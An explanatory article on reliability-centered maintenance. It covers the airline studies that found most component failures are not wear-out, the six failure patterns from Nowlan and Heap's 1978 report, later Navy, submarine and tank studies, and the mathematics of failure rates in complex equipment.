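# Reliability-centered maintenance and the finding that most component failures are not wear-out

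## Scheduled overhaul, and why airlines began to doubt it

Reliability-centered maintenance is a method for deciding which maintenance tasks a machine should receive, and how often. Engineers at US airlines developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and the US armed forces, the nuclear power industry and many factories later adopted it. The method rests on a finding from airline failure records that most types of aircraft component do not become markedly more likely to fail as they age. Overhauling such a component at a fixed age therefore does little to prevent failures, and mechanics often do better to look for signs that a particular unit is about to fail. Nowlan and Heap (1978), two United Airlines managers, describe the finding and the method at length in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)*, a report for the US Department of Defense.

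### Some terms

To maintenance engineers, an *item* is any part, assembly or system whose failures they count as one thing. A car tire can be an item, and so can the whole car. A *simple item*, such as a bicycle brake pad, can fail in only one or a few ways. A *complex item* can fail in many ways, like a washing machine, which stops if its pump, motor, door lock or control board gives out. Each way of failing is a *failure mode*, such as a blocked pump or a snapped belt in the washing machine.

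A *functional failure* is the inability of an item to meet a specified standard of performance. A refrigerator that still runs but cools only to 12°C has suffered a functional failure if its owner needs 5°C.

The *conditional probability of failure* is the chance that an item which has survived to a given age fails in the next interval. Suppose a hotel buys 100 kettles on the same day. After three years 80 still work, and 8 of those fail during the fourth year. The conditional probability of failure for the fourth year is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Dividing by the original 100 would give 8%, which understates the risk because it includes the 20 kettles that had already failed. If S(t) is the share of units still working at age t, the conditional probability of failure over the next interval of length d is (S(t) − S(t + d)) / S(t). When this probability rises markedly beyond some age, engineers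 call the pattern *wear-out*, even if no part is visibly worn.

### Overhaul at a fixed age

Early aircraft were simple and very unreliable. *The Development of Scheduled Maintenance Programs for Naval Aircraft* (Rose, 1984) reports that scheduled maintenance often meant more or less rebuilding the machine for each flight. As designs improved, mechanics rebuilt aircraft less often, but through the Second World War they still aimed to make equipment like new. Around the 1930s, the US Department of Commerce and other agencies began to require inspections and overhauls of aircraft, engines and equipment at fixed intervals, according to *Nowlan and Heap's reliability-based maintenance method* (Zwingelstein, 2015).

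Under this policy each item had an *age limit*, a fixed operating age at which mechanics overhauled or discarded every unit regardless of its condition. For an overhaul, they removed the unit from the aircraft, a workshop dismantled and restored it, and it returned to service with its age reset to zero. Airlines called this "hard time" maintenance. *The MSG-2 Commercial Airline Concept* (A'Hearn, 1977) gives the example of the Douglas DC-3, a 1930s airliner. Its operators periodically replaced and overhauled the components that affected safety, and every three years they stripped and inspected the airframe. The experts who chose those intervals had little evidence for them.

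Scheduled overhaul rested on the belief that parts wear out. According to Nowlan and Heap, in a passage reproduced by the building-engineering guide WBDG, the old reasoning was that more frequent overhaul gave more protection, so the only remaining problem was to find the right age limit. This reasoning is sound for some items. A'Hearn lists tires, hoses and brake pads among the parts that do wear out. It was natural to suppose that a machine made of such parts would behave in the same way.

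The policy was also hard to test while it was in force. An engineer could conclude from an early failure that the age limit was too long, and could take a unit that reached the limit in working order as a sign that the limit was effective. Because mechanics removed every surviving unit at that point, nobody learned how older ones would have behaved.

Cost made the question urgent. Each generation of aircraft was more complex than the last and needed more highly trained people and more expensive test equipment. A'Hearn judges that DC-3-style maintenance would have kept modern aircraft on the ground for up to half their lives.

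### What the failure records showed

By the late 1950s the airlines had enough operating data to study whether overhaul worked. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which regulated their maintenance, also wanted to know. Nowlan and Heap write that the agency could not control the failure rates of some engine types by any feasible change in the content or frequency of overhauls. In 1960 the FAA and the airlines formed a task force to find out what scheduled maintenance could do. Its work led to a joint reliability program, issued in November 1961, whose introduction stated that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics".

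That sentence is cautious and allows for items that do benefit from an age limit. But it contradicted the assumption regulators had used to set limits for some thirty years, and it let airlines collect evidence they could not get under the old policy.

Hyde (1965), an English visitor, describes how they did so in *Report on Visit to Four North American Airlines*, which covers two days of talks at United's San Francisco base with a group that included Nowlan and Heap. United had begun a program for electronic components as early as 1958. A component qualified if its records showed no deterioration with time, even when it failed fairly often. In December 1961 the airline started on the joint FAA and industry program for engines. The program measured reliability by the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns and let the airline lengthen the time between overhauls quickly. If shutdowns passed an "alert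 rate", a review of the corrective action followed.

This amounted to an experiment, because if overhauls kept engines reliable, longer gaps between them should have produced more shutdowns, and the alert rate would have shown it. Hyde records the program as a general success. United then adopted its own scheme, in which engines kept aging while the airline examined a sample of the oldest. The standards were 0.3 shutdowns and 0.5 premature removals per 1,000 engine hours. Aging stopped only if the engines missed those standards, a critical failure mode appeared to depend on time, and no engineering fix was available.

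From February 1963 United ran a similar trial on a few major mechanical components. By the time of Hyde's visit, its cabin turbocompressors, which supply pressurized air, had an overhaul limit of 8,900 hours, and its Freon compressors had gone past 6,600. Both were more reliable than they had been under the original, much shorter limits. The longer limits may not have caused the improvement, since engineers were also modifying equipment in those years. The sample was also biased, because the trial accepted only components that had already shown a negligible change in failure rate with age. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the short limits had been keeping failure rates low.

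United's analysts divided the time since overhaul into intervals of 100 to 400 hours, calculated the conditional probability of failure in each, and plotted the running total against age. If the probability is the same in every interval, the points fall on a straight line. Wear-out would make the line steepen with age. A steep stretch at the start is a sign of *infant mortality*, a raised probability of failure just after manufacture, installation or overhaul. The analysts wanted at least 20 points before they trusted a plot. They also knew that the far end of the plot, where wear-out would appear, was the least reliable part because few units survived that long.

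By 1965, United's engineers had concluded from such plots that scheduled overhauls of components were "virtually never necessary". Hyde recorded what they said without checking it against other airlines, and the engineers had a program to defend. Many of their colleagues still doubted that statistics could settle the matter.

They also complained that the FAA wanted a separate justification for extending the limit of any component that failed 0.5 times or more per 1,000 hours. At a rate of 0.5, a component fails every 2,000 hours on average, but United tied its limits to airframe checks, most of which came at about 6,000 hours. If the conditional probability of failure is constant, only about one unit in twenty reaches 6,000 hours without failing, so the limit has no effect on the rest.

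Nowlan and Heap later stated the general result more carefully than the engineers of 1965 had. They concluded that a policy based exclusively on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", whatever the age limit.

### From a decision diagram to the 1978 report

Airlines that knew most overhauls were useless still had to decide what maintenance to do instead. In 1965 United devised a rudimentary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions to determine which maintenance task, if any, an item needed. The Boeing 747 was the chance to apply the idea to a whole aircraft, and its size alone made an orderly way of choosing tasks necessary. Airlines, manufacturers and the FAA set up a Maintenance Steering Group for the 747. Rose dates the group to 1967, while A'Hearn dates it to July 1968. Its handbook, known as MSG-1, appeared in 1968.

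As a result, far fewer components had age limits. By Rose's count, the DC-8, an early jet, entered service with 339 scheduled removal tasks, while the 747 started with eight. Rose also sees a benefit in the timing, because designers could for the first time learn what their choices would cost in maintenance while those choices were still cheap to change.

A second group then took out the details peculiar to the 747 and published a general version, MSG-2, in 1970. Planners applied it to the new Lockheed L-1011 and Douglas DC-10, and afterwards to older aircraft. As A'Hearn sets it out, the analyst asks four questions in order:

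1. Does the failure harm safety? If so, the item needs a scheduled task or a change of design.
2. Is the loss of the function hidden from the crew, with a harmful effect on safety? If so, it needs a task, usually a check that the function still works.
3. Can mechanics detect the failure as it approaches? If so, a periodic inspection is usually the answer.
4. Has anyone demonstrated that reliability falls with age? If so, replacement at a fixed interval is usually right.

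An item that draws four noes gets no scheduled maintenance at all.

Under the older policy, an item had an age limit unless somebody successfully argued against it, whereas under MSG-2 an age limit is the last option considered and is set only where there is evidence for it. According to A'Hearn, 99% of the Boeing 707's components had hard-time limits when it entered service, and 40% did by 1977. For the 747, the share was 0.3%.

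The Department of Defense was watching because the cost of running its aircraft was rising while the airlines' costs fell. In 1972 the Navy asked Lockheed whether the L-1011's maintenance program could be adapted to the P-3, a patrol aircraft, and United joined the work as a consultant. One of the services argued at first that military flying was too different for any airline practice to apply. But in the 1974 budget hearings, Congress complained that the military was overhauling fewer aircraft each year than planned, at a higher cost, and the department adopted MSG-2 that year.

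By the time A'Hearn wrote, in November 1977, people in the department were already calling the approach "reliability-centered maintenance", although Rose credits the term to the report that followed. The department commissioned that report from United as a guide for many kinds of military equipment, and Nowlan and Heap, who wrote it, gave a preview at an engineering conference in January 1978. Nowlan and Heap (1978) explained in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* that the programs were "reliability-centered" because they aimed to achieve the safety and reliability inherent in the equipment at the lowest cost. Maintenance can preserve this inherent reliability, which designers build into a machine, but cannot add to it.

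The paper recognized only four types of scheduled task. Mechanics can inspect an item for a potential failure, meaning a detectable sign that a functional failure is coming. They can rework the item before it reaches a maximum age, or discard it before it reaches one. They can also inspect it for a failure that has already happened without the crew noticing. Two of the four tasks are age limits, which the method still allowed but required to be justified for each item.

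The full report appeared in December 1978. Its evidence on age was a count of United's components, sorted into six patterns of failure.

Revision of the airline handbook continued in parallel. MSG-3, published in 1980, starts from the consequences of a failure, and manufacturers still use it to draw up the first maintenance program for a new airliner, according to SKYbrary's *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)*. When the regulators' policy board for such programs met in May 2025, it was working from Revision 2023.1 and expected Revision 2025.1 that year (IMRBPB, 2025). Outside aviation, the method spread mainly through John Moubray, a consultant who adapted it for general industry from the late 1980s under the name RCM2.

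## Six patterns of failure with age, and the studies that repeated the count

The count in the 1978 report began as a collection of separate curves of conditional probability against age, one for each type of component, which United's analysts drew from workshop records. Nowlan and Heap give the arithmetic of one interval for the JT8D-7, a Pratt & Whitney jet engine that powered the Boeing 737. In their example 69.2% of the engines survived to 1,000 operating hours and 63.9% survived to 1,200, so 5.3% of the original engines failed between those ages. But only 69.2% were still running at the start of the interval, which makes the conditional probability of failure

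(0.692 − 0.639) / 0.692 = 0.053 / 0.692 ≈ 0.077,

or about 7.7%, which gives one point on the curve.

One point is not enough to judge aging, but the same figures allow a rough comparison. If the engines had failed at a steady rate over their first 1,000 hours, about 7.1% of the survivors would have failed in each 200-hour interval, because 0.929 to the fifth power is 0.692. At 7.7%, an engine past 1,000 hours was only slightly more likely to fail than a younger one, and the figures show no age at which the engines began to wear out.

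Failures are fairly easy to count because most leave a repair record, but the units at risk are harder to count because many are still running when the analyst looks and the oldest records may be gone. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* describes how SUBMEPP, the US Navy office that plans submarine maintenance, dealt with this. If the records cover only the 1990s, a valve that entered service between January 1988 and January 1997 spent its whole third year inside that window, provided it lasted, so it counts as one unit at risk in the third year. A valve that entered service in July 1987 counts as half a unit, because only half its third year falls inside the window. The method doesn't require following any valve through its whole life. Tim Allen, the SUBMEPP analyst who wrote the paper, compares it to reading obituaries. A reader with some days' newspapers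 and a census can work out that people are more likely to die at eighty than at thirty, without collecting eighty years of newspapers.

### The six patterns

United's curves fell into six basic shapes, which Nowlan and Heap lettered A to F.

| Pattern | Conditional probability of failure as the item ages | Share of United's items |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and steady, then a marked rise (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
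| B | Steady or slowly rising, then a marked rise | 2% |
| C | A slow rise throughout, with no age at which it steepens | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a plateau | 7% |
| E | The same at every age | 14% |
| F | High at first, then steady or rising very slowly | 68% |

Engineers had expected a very different result. Peltz, Colabella and colleagues (2004) report in *The Effects of Equipment Age on Mission-Critical Failure Rates* that papers and textbooks of the late 1950s and 1960s presented two curves relating failure to age, A and B. Together, these fitted 6% of United's items.

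The items that did wear out were mostly simple. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide for Facilities and Collateral Equipment* (2008) lists tires, brake pads, compressor blades and structural members as typical of patterns A and B, and says that most complex items follow one of the other four. Aircraft piston engines are complex but follow pattern B. Peltz and colleagues note that a complex item can wear out like a simple one if a single failure mode causes a large share of its failures. Turbine engines, which replaced piston engines on airliners, follow pattern C. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a trade-press guide to the 1978 report, says that Nowlan and Heap thought pattern F applied particularly to electronic equipment.

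NASA prints the same six curves in a different order, so curves have to be matched across sources by shape rather than by letter. NASA's Type E is the bathtub, and its Type B is infant mortality followed by a flat stretch.

### What the percentages count

The best-known figure from the 1978 report, 89%, is the sum of patterns D, E and F (7% + 14% + 68%). These items had no wear-out zone, so an age limit could not improve their reliability. Patterns A, B and C make up the other 11%. In pattern C, the risk of failure grows with age but never turns sharply upward, so the curve shows no clear age for an overhaul. Adding C to D, E and F gives 94%, the share of items without an identifiable wear-out age.

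According to NAVSEA's *RCM Handbook*, a 2007 manual from the US Navy command that builds and maintains ships, the United figures came from a study of 139 aircraft components and pieces of equipment. The 11% would then be about 15 types of item, and the 2% in pattern B about three. If United had analyzed a few more components, the smaller percentages could easily have changed.

Each percentage is a share of item types, not of failures, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose an airline has ten types of pump and only one wears out. If that type fails 60 times a year and each of the other nine types fails five times a year, then 10% of the types wear out, but they produce 57% of the failures (60 of 105). With other failure rates, the share of failures could be smaller than the share of types. The percentages also do not directly measure the risk of accidents, because a type of item that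 fails often may be harmless when it does.

Writers nevertheless often say that 89% of failures are random. Reliable's *Rethinking Maintenance* objects to the overuse of the number but still accepts this version as technically accurate for aviation. NASA's guide correctly introduces the figures as percentages of equipment, but later in the same section it reports that across three studies "random failures are between 77 and 92 percent of the total failures", which none of the three counts supports.

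The word "random" is also used inconsistently. Reliability engineers normally use it for a failure rate that stays constant with age, which describes only pattern E, or 14% of United's items. Trainers usually label A, B and C "age-related" and D, E and F "random", but pattern F, by far the largest group, starts with infant mortality, so its failure rate does change with age. The maintenance consultants Ron Moore and Doug Plucknette make this complaint in Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair*. They prefer to count every curve that is flat for part of its length, which includes all but C and gives 83% to 97% of the equipment, depending on the study.

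Their way of counting also has a weakness, because it groups the bathtub curve, which ends in marked wear-out, with the curves that are flat somewhere. Only the right-hand end of the curve matters when deciding whether to set an age limit, and dividing A, B and C from D, E and F works well enough for that purpose. The same division is a poor guide to what happens to a unit in its first weeks.

### Broberg and the surface ships

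Later investigators sorted other equipment into the same six patterns. The table below adds up their results, as NAVSEA and SUBMEPP report them. Pattern A appears in two columns because it is a bathtub curve, which has both infant mortality and wear-out.

| Count | Equipment | Marked wear-out (A, B) | Slow rise (C) | No wear-out (D, E, F) | Infant mortality (A, F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United (Nowlan and Heap) | Airliner components | 6% | 5% | 89% | 72% |
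| Broberg, 1973 | Aircraft components | 4% | 4% | 92% | 69% |
| US Navy, 1982 | Surface-ship components | 20% | 3% | 77% | 32% |
| US Navy, 1993 | Navy equipment | 6% | none listed | 93% | 39% |
| SUBMEPP, about 2001 | Submarine components | 12% | 17% | 71% | 8% |

Broberg's results are very close to United's. No pattern differs by more than four percentage points, and infant mortality followed by a flat stretch is again the most common, at 66%. NASA places the study in Sweden and spells the name "Bromberg". Neither NASA nor NAVSEA gives the number of components or explains how Broberg chose them, so it is hard to judge how much the agreement proves. It makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to United's workshops, but it is weaker evidence about machines in general because both counts dealt with aircraft.

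The Navy's study of surface ships is more informative because its results differed from the airline's. (Most accounts date it to 1982, though NAVSEA gives 1983.) About 20% of the ship components wore out at an identifiable age, compared with 6% at United. The difference was almost entirely in pattern B, which described 17% of the ship components but only 2% of United's. Infant mortality was much less common on the ships, and 42% of the components had a constant failure rate.

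Navy engineers attributed the extra wear-out partly to corrosion, since many of the components worked in or near salt water. They explained the low number of recorded infant-mortality failures by noting that the Navy tests and runs in its ships thoroughly before they enter service, so many early failures happen before the official record begins. Both explanations are plausible, but the engineers offered them after seeing the results, and Reliabilityweb's submarine paper, which reports them, describes no test of either.

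The infant-mortality figures in the last column of the table range from 8% to 72%, much more widely than the share of items that wore out. If the explanation about testing is right, this is partly because the organizations started counting at different points in a unit's life. An airline that installs an untested unit records its early failures, while a navy that first runs the unit for months in trials does not. The infant-mortality figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing aircraft with ships. The wear-out figures are less affected because they depend on failures late in a unit's life.

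In the 1993 Navy count, for which NAVSEA gives almost no detail, 93% of the equipment showed no wear-out, which is again close to the airline figures. A marine setting evidently does not always produce the surface-ship result, and the mix of equipment in the sample probably matters at least as much as the salt water.

### The submarine analysis

SUBMEPP began drawing age curves in 1998 and published much more about its method. After about three years it had covered 52 types of component, from hull valves and the ship's whistle to refrigeration plants and turbine generators. An engineer read each repair record, assigned it to a failure mode and judged whether the component had lost its function. Software then calculated the percentage of components that failed in each age interval, usually 12 months, and fitted a straight line and a simple curve to the points.

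Thirty-seven types of component (71%) showed no lasting rise in failures after the early years, nine (17%) showed a steady rise and six (12%) wore out at an identifiable age. Of the six that wore out, one followed the bathtub curve and five followed pattern B. According to Reliabilityweb's paper, all five were valves or worked much like valves. The components with a steady rise tended to be more complex. The paper suggests that each of their failure modes may have had a definite wear-out age, but that these ages differed, so the combined curve rose gradually.

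None of the fitted lines for the flat and steadily rising components was perfectly level, so SUBMEPP needed a rule for when a slope counted as aging. It assigned a component to pattern C only if the annual failure rate rose by more than 0.003 per year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. At a slope of exactly 0.003, a component that starts with a 10% chance of failing each year takes 33 years to reach 20%, an increase SUBMEPP considered too slight to call wear-out.

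The rule makes sense for a component that fails that often, but it can miss wear-out in more reliable ones. If a component's failure rate doubles from 4% to 8% a year over 14 years, its average slope is 0.04 divided by 14, or about 0.0029, and SUBMEPP would have counted it as flat. Some components in the flat group had slightly rising lines, according to Reliabilityweb's paper. A threshold proportional to each component's starting rate might have moved a few of them into pattern C. The share without wear-out would then fall somewhat below 71%, but a large part of that share would have to be misclassified before wear-out became the usual case.

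SUBMEPP also had to decide when to treat a component as new again. One approach restarts its age at zero after any repair that renews it, which is the right choice for studying how the hardware ages. The other restarts its age only after a renewal credited in the maintenance system, which in practice usually meant a planned overhaul. This second approach is suited to testing whether the overhaul schedule helps, and SUBMEPP used it for most of its curves.

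Counting unscheduled replacements as renewals can change which pattern a component matches. SUBMEPP tried both approaches on a desurger, a device that smooths out pressure surges, whose rubber bladder began to fail much more often at 133 months. When the analysts counted unscheduled replacements as renewals, the curve turned sharply upward and matched pattern B. When they counted only planned renewals, some desurgers classed as old contained new bladders, and the curve rose gently, matching pattern C. Some of the nine types with a steady rise may therefore have a definite wear-out age that counting only planned renewals obscured, and planned replacement could be more useful for them than their curves suggest.

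Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between submarines and airliners. About 15 of United's 139 types fell into patterns A, B and C, compared with 15 of SUBMEPP's 52. If both sets were random samples, the 95% ranges would be roughly 7% to 17% for the airline and 18% to 42% for the submarines, which do not overlap. But neither set was a random sample. SUBMEPP's 52 types were the ones its engineers had studied by then, and most were mechanical, whereas electronics make up much of a modern airliner. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the difference comes from the sea, the equipment or the method of counting.

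### Tanks and rock crushers

Peltz and colleagues at the research organization RAND found that age clearly affected how often tanks failed. The US Army was deciding which of its aging vehicles to rebuild, and many officers believed that older tanks broke down more often, but nobody had good statistics. The researchers counted the failures that left a tank unable to carry out its mission among 1,567 M1 Abrams tanks from the Army's six active heavy divisions. They used about a year of records per tank, from between April 1999 and January 2001, and controlled for how far each tank had driven and where it was based.

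Failures rose by 5% for each year of a tank's age, give or take two percentage points. At 5% a year, a 14-year-old tank would have about twice as many failures as a new one. At 3% it would have about 1.5 times as many, and at 7% about 2.6 times as many.

This seems to conflict with the 89% partly because the studies counted different things. United followed a component from one shop visit to the next and estimated how likely it was to fail. RAND counted all the failures of a whole tank, which has thousands of parts and which mechanics repair repeatedly without resetting its age. Even if only a tenth of the part types in a tank wear out, their failures can still raise the tank's total, as the one bad type of pump did in the airline example. The studies also measured age differently. United used operating hours, while RAND used calendar years and held distance constant, so RAND's figure would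 include any damage from standing in the weather.

The doubling is also gradual. In the fitted model, failures rise by the same percentage every year, with no age at which they suddenly accelerate. For a single component, that would be pattern C, which has no clear age for an overhaul.

The details fit Nowlan and Heap's distinction between simple and complex items fairly well. Aging was strongest among the cheap parts, which in the M1 are typically simple and fail mainly through wear and tear. Expensive parts, which tend to be more complex and fail in many ways, showed less aging. Basic hardware, hydraulics and the main gun had some of the largest increases with age. In some subsystems the effect faded after a certain age. The researchers think this happened because most of the original parts had failed and been replaced by then.

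Their evidence is limited because they compared older tanks with newer ones over roughly one year instead of following the same tanks as they aged. The researchers also did not know the ages of the tanks' parts. The newer tanks were largely a different version, the M1A2, with digital fire-control equipment in place of analog, so for that subsystem the study could not fully separate the effect of age from the effect of design. Failure rates also differed between bases, perhaps because of climate or maintenance habits. Even so, the estimate for the tank as a whole is strong enough to rule out a careless reading of the 1978 finding, that equipment does not get worse with age.

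Research on military aircraft supports the same conclusion. RAND's *Aging Aircraft* reports that earlier studies of maintenance done on the aircraft itself consistently found that the workload grew with age, but that few analyses had looked at aging components. Workload is a looser measure than failures because it includes inspections and precautionary repairs. Still, a planner budgeting for an old fleet cannot assume that the total maintenance cost will stay flat just because most components' failure rates don't rise with age.

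In mining, abrasion, metal fatigue, cavitation (damage from collapsing bubbles in a liquid) and corrosion dominate, according to Reliable's article on the 89% figure, which calls it "irresponsible" to pretend that only 11% of failures there depend on use. Although its author has spent a career promoting condition monitoring, the article recommends fixed intervals for a jaw crusher, which breaks rock between two heavy plates. Engineers derive these intervals from failure history and the physics of wear. The article also recommends closer monitoring if the owner runs a part beyond its normal life, which is 24,000 hours for the bearings on the crusher's main shaft.

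The engineering argument is sound, since a plate that crushes rock loses metal with every ton, much as a tire loses rubber. But the article describes no count of mining components comparable to United's 139 or the Navy's 52, so it gives good reason to expect a higher share of wear-out in a mine without showing how much higher. It is also consistent with the 1978 report, which never denied that simple items in direct contact with an abrasive wear out. NASA's guide strongly favors condition monitoring but likewise keeps fixed intervals for parts subject to abrasion, erosion, corrosion or fatigue. It is a mistake to assume that a percentage found for one kind of equipment holds for another.

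### Doubts about the sample

Nobody seems to have published a list of the items behind the 1978 percentages. Nowlan and Heap described their source only as reliability analyses United had carried out over a number of years. NASA labels the data "UAL 1968", and NAVSEA's handbook gives the figure of 139 components without a breakdown. An outsider therefore cannot check which components United included, or whether another analyst would sort the curves the same way. Moore and Plucknette point out in Reliabilityweb that few people know the underlying databases and that the published charts have no time scales. The missing scales matter because the early period of high risk might last a day for an electronic instrument and a year for a transformer. A curve that stays flat for 2,000 hours also supports a much weaker conclusion than one flat for 20,000.

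The sample may also have leaned toward items that do not wear out. If many of the 139 items came from programs like the mechanical trial that Hyde saw, which screened out components with signs of aging, 89% is too high even for United's own fleet. The available evidence does not settle whether they did.

A biased sample can still refute the old policy's assumption that practically all equipment wears out, because the hundred or so types of component without wear-out are counterexamples however United picked them. Neither the 1978 count nor the repeat counts can show what share of components wear out in some other fleet or factory, which would require a representative sample of that equipment. The repeat counts do show that the broad result held when other organizations used their own records. Even SUBMEPP's count, which found the most aging, found none in 71% of types. A maintenance planner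 doesn't need the percentages, because the method requires evidence about the particular item.

A more technical objection is that overhauls can hide wear-out. Suppose a pump begins to wear out at 10,000 hours, but the airline overhauls every pump at 6,000. The records will contain no pump older than 6,000 hours, and the curve will be flat. NAVSEA accepts the point and warns against concluding from patterns D, E and F that some items never degrade. In some cases, it says, the item's life ended before wear-out became evident, perhaps because mechanics had removed it for restoration or replaced it with an improved version.

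An engineer can safely conclude from the pump's flat curve that an overhaul at 3,000 hours would be no better than one at 6,000, but not that it would be safe to stop overhauling. To find that out, the engineer has to lengthen the interval and look at the failures again. The evidence from such tests is better than the objection suggests. United let engines and components run well past their old limits in the 1960s and did not see the rise in failures that the old theory predicted. SUBMEPP's records contain a similar test, because the Navy had extended many overhaul intervals in the early 1980s. According to Reliabilityweb's paper, most of the components in the flat groups had once had intervals half as long. The shorter intervals had therefore not been preventing a wave of wear-out failures just beyond the old limit.

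Longer intervals provide data on older equipment, but only up to some age, and the data become sparse before that age is reached. If 100 engines start together and fail at the JT8D-7's rate of 7.7% per 200 hours, only about nine will reach 6,000 hours without a failure. The expected number of failures among those nine in the next 200 hours is 0.7, or 1.4 if the risk suddenly doubles at 6,000 hours. An analyst could not detect that difference from one such group. An airline with many engines can combine several years of records, but the engines may be modified over that time, and NAVSEA warns that the shape of a curve depends heavily on the equipment's exact configuration.

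For some items, it does not matter how failure rates change beyond the ages observed. NAVSEA gives the example of a ship's bridge windows, whose glass degrades so slowly that the ship will be gone before anyone notices. It matters more when owners keep machines longer than they planned. Only two of the tanks in RAND's main sample were as old as 15 years, but the Army expected to keep the M1 for up to 30 more. The researchers warned against assuming that the 5% annual increase would continue beyond the ages they had observed.

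SUBMEPP made a similar distinction when it reviewed the torpedo tubes of Trident submarines. The maintenance plan required replacing the hydraulic power cylinders every 160 months. The failure curve for the cylinders that operate each tube's slide valve was nearly flat, falling very slightly, and most of the recorded defects were leaks that had not yet stopped anything from working. Pressure and timing tests could also reveal a deteriorating cylinder early enough to repair it. The engineer deleted the scheduled replacement, which cut the expected lifetime cost of the class by $2.3 million. SUBMEPP called this a cost "avoidance" that would become an actual saving only if the cylinders kept behaving the same way for the rest of the submarines' lives. If a failure could endanger the crew and no inspection could detect it in advance, SUBMEPP thought it more appropriate to lengthen the interval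 than to abolish it.

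## Why complex equipment shows no wear-out age, and what an overhaul limit then does

The flat curves are puzzling at first, because most machine parts do deteriorate. Metal fatigues, seals harden and bearings lose their smooth surfaces. Nowlan and Heap began their explanation with a model of a single part. The part's resistance to failure declines with use, and it fails the first time the stress of operation exceeds the resistance it has left. Stress fluctuates with loads, temperatures and hard landings, and parts from the same batch start with slightly different resistance and lose it at different rates.

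Small differences between parts can have a large effect on the age at which they fail. Nowlan and Heap gave the example of two nearly identical parts, one of which fails at 850 hours and the other at 1,300. This can happen if a stress peak at 850 hours just exceeds the first part's resistance but falls just short of the second's, which then runs until a later peak. An inspector who measured both parts at 800 hours might have found no meaningful difference between them.

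If an item has only one failure mode, its units fail at ages clustered around an average, which is why tires have a wear-out age. A complex item has many failure modes, each with its own average failure age. Nowlan and Heap argued that its failures therefore spread over the whole range of ages, and no single age stands out unless one mode dominates.

### Adding up the parts

That argument leaves something out. The *hazard rate* is the conditional probability of failure per hour, taken over an interval so short that the item hardly ages within it. If any one part's failure stops the unit, the hazards of the parts add up, because the chance that something fails in the next minute is the sum of the small chances for each part:

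h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + hₙ(t).

*Lower and upper bounds of the superposition of renewal processes and extensions* (Wu, 2022) uses this sum as the starting point for a system of aging parts. If every term rises with age and no part has been renewed, the total rises too.

A unit might have ten parts with mean lives of 2,000 hours, 4,000 hours and so on up to 20,000, each wearing out so strongly that its hazard quadruples whenever its age doubles. The hazard of the whole unit would then quadruple in the same way, and its first failure would come at about 1,880 hours on average. The unit would wear out as markedly as any of its parts, even though their mean lives differ widely.

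If each part's wear-out began abruptly instead, the equipment's total failure rate would rise in steps. *Analytical Hazard Representations for Use in Reliability, Mortality and Simulation Studies* (Acar, 1978) notes that a system's hazard may be "bumpy" for this reason. With enough small steps, the rise would look gradual, like pattern C. Differences in the parts' average wear-out ages can therefore explain why a curve has no sharp corner, but not why it is level.

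When a unit has very many parts, its hazard may rise too little before the first failure to matter. Suppose a unit has 1,000 parts, each with a hazard of one failure per million hours when new, rising steadily to twice that at 10,000 hours. The unit's hazard starts at one failure per 1,000 hours. On average, its first failure comes a little before 1,000 hours, when the hazard has risen by only about a tenth. The rise is this small only if new parts have an appreciable risk of failing. Where the risk starts at practically zero, as in the ten-part unit, adding more parts makes the first failure come sooner but doesn't flatten the curve.

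EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear plants from the US electricity industry's research institute, gives nine reasons why failure rates look constant. The first, which is close to Nowlan and Heap's, is that a complex component may have 20 or 30 wear-out mechanisms on very different time scales. The guide also cites a rule of thumb from statistics textbooks that five or more such mechanisms are enough to make the rate look roughly constant. But the guide describes equipment that people repair, and repairs change the combined failure rate.

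### Parts of mixed age

If the owner of the ten-part unit replaces only the part that fails each time, the unit soon contains parts of many ages. Each replacement swaps an old part for a new one, which lowers the unit's hazard. Wu points out that the drop is largest when the failed part was the oldest. The other parts keep aging, which raises the hazard, and over a long period the two effects balance.

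The level at which they balance depends only on the mean lives. A part that lasts 2,000 hours on average, and that the owner always replaces, fails 0.5 times per 1,000 hours in the long run, whether its lives are tightly bunched or widely spread. The 4,000-hour part fails 0.25 times per 1,000 hours, and so on. For all ten parts, the rate per hour is

1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + … + 1/20,000 ≈ 0.00146,

or about one failure every 683 hours.

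The timing of the failures also becomes nearly random. As the number of parts grows, the times between system failures approach an exponential distribution, the pattern produced by a constant hazard, almost regardless of how the individual parts wear out. R. F. Drenick proved this in 1960, under conditions that Collins and Huzurbazar (2014) set out in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*. The parts must fail independently, any one failure must stop the system, and the failed part must be replaced or fully repaired at once. Each part must account for only a negligible share of the failures, and the system must have run long enough to reach a steady state.

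Telephone engineers had already encountered the same mathematics. An exchange that serves thousands of subscribers receives calls at random, even though each subscriber may call at fairly regular times. Collins and Huzurbazar also tested how many parts are needed for the theorem to hold approximately in practice. In one simulation, ten parts were enough to bring the system close to an exponential distribution, but more were needed when they mixed several kinds of wear-out distribution.

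The ten-part unit above meets one condition poorly because, as in the earlier case, it has a dominant failure mode. Its shortest-lived part causes 34% of the failures (0.5 out of 1.46 per 1,000 hours), so the records would still show some of that part's own failure timing.

The failure rate can also take a long time to level off. With the steep wear-out assumed earlier, a new ten-part unit has only about 0.1 failures in its first 1,000 hours, against 1.46 per 1,000 hours once its parts are of mixed age. Failures in a new fleet would therefore increase more than tenfold before leveling off. The 1953 paper *Failure of Complex Equipment* already treated equipment with all-new parts separately from equipment that had run for a long time with failed parts replaced. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* cautions that equipment often does not last long enough to reach the steady state.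 The Army's tanks may show the same transition, since in some subsystems the effect of age faded once most of the original parts had been replaced.

United counted a component's age from its last visit to the workshop, so the mixed ages of its parts matter for the airline's curves. If mechanics replaced only the failed part, a ten-part component with a recorded age of zero still contained nine old parts. Hours since the visit were then a poor measure of its wear. An overhaul that renewed every part would have reset the component's actual age to zero, so mixed ages would not explain a flat curve after such an overhaul.

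### Random stress and random damage

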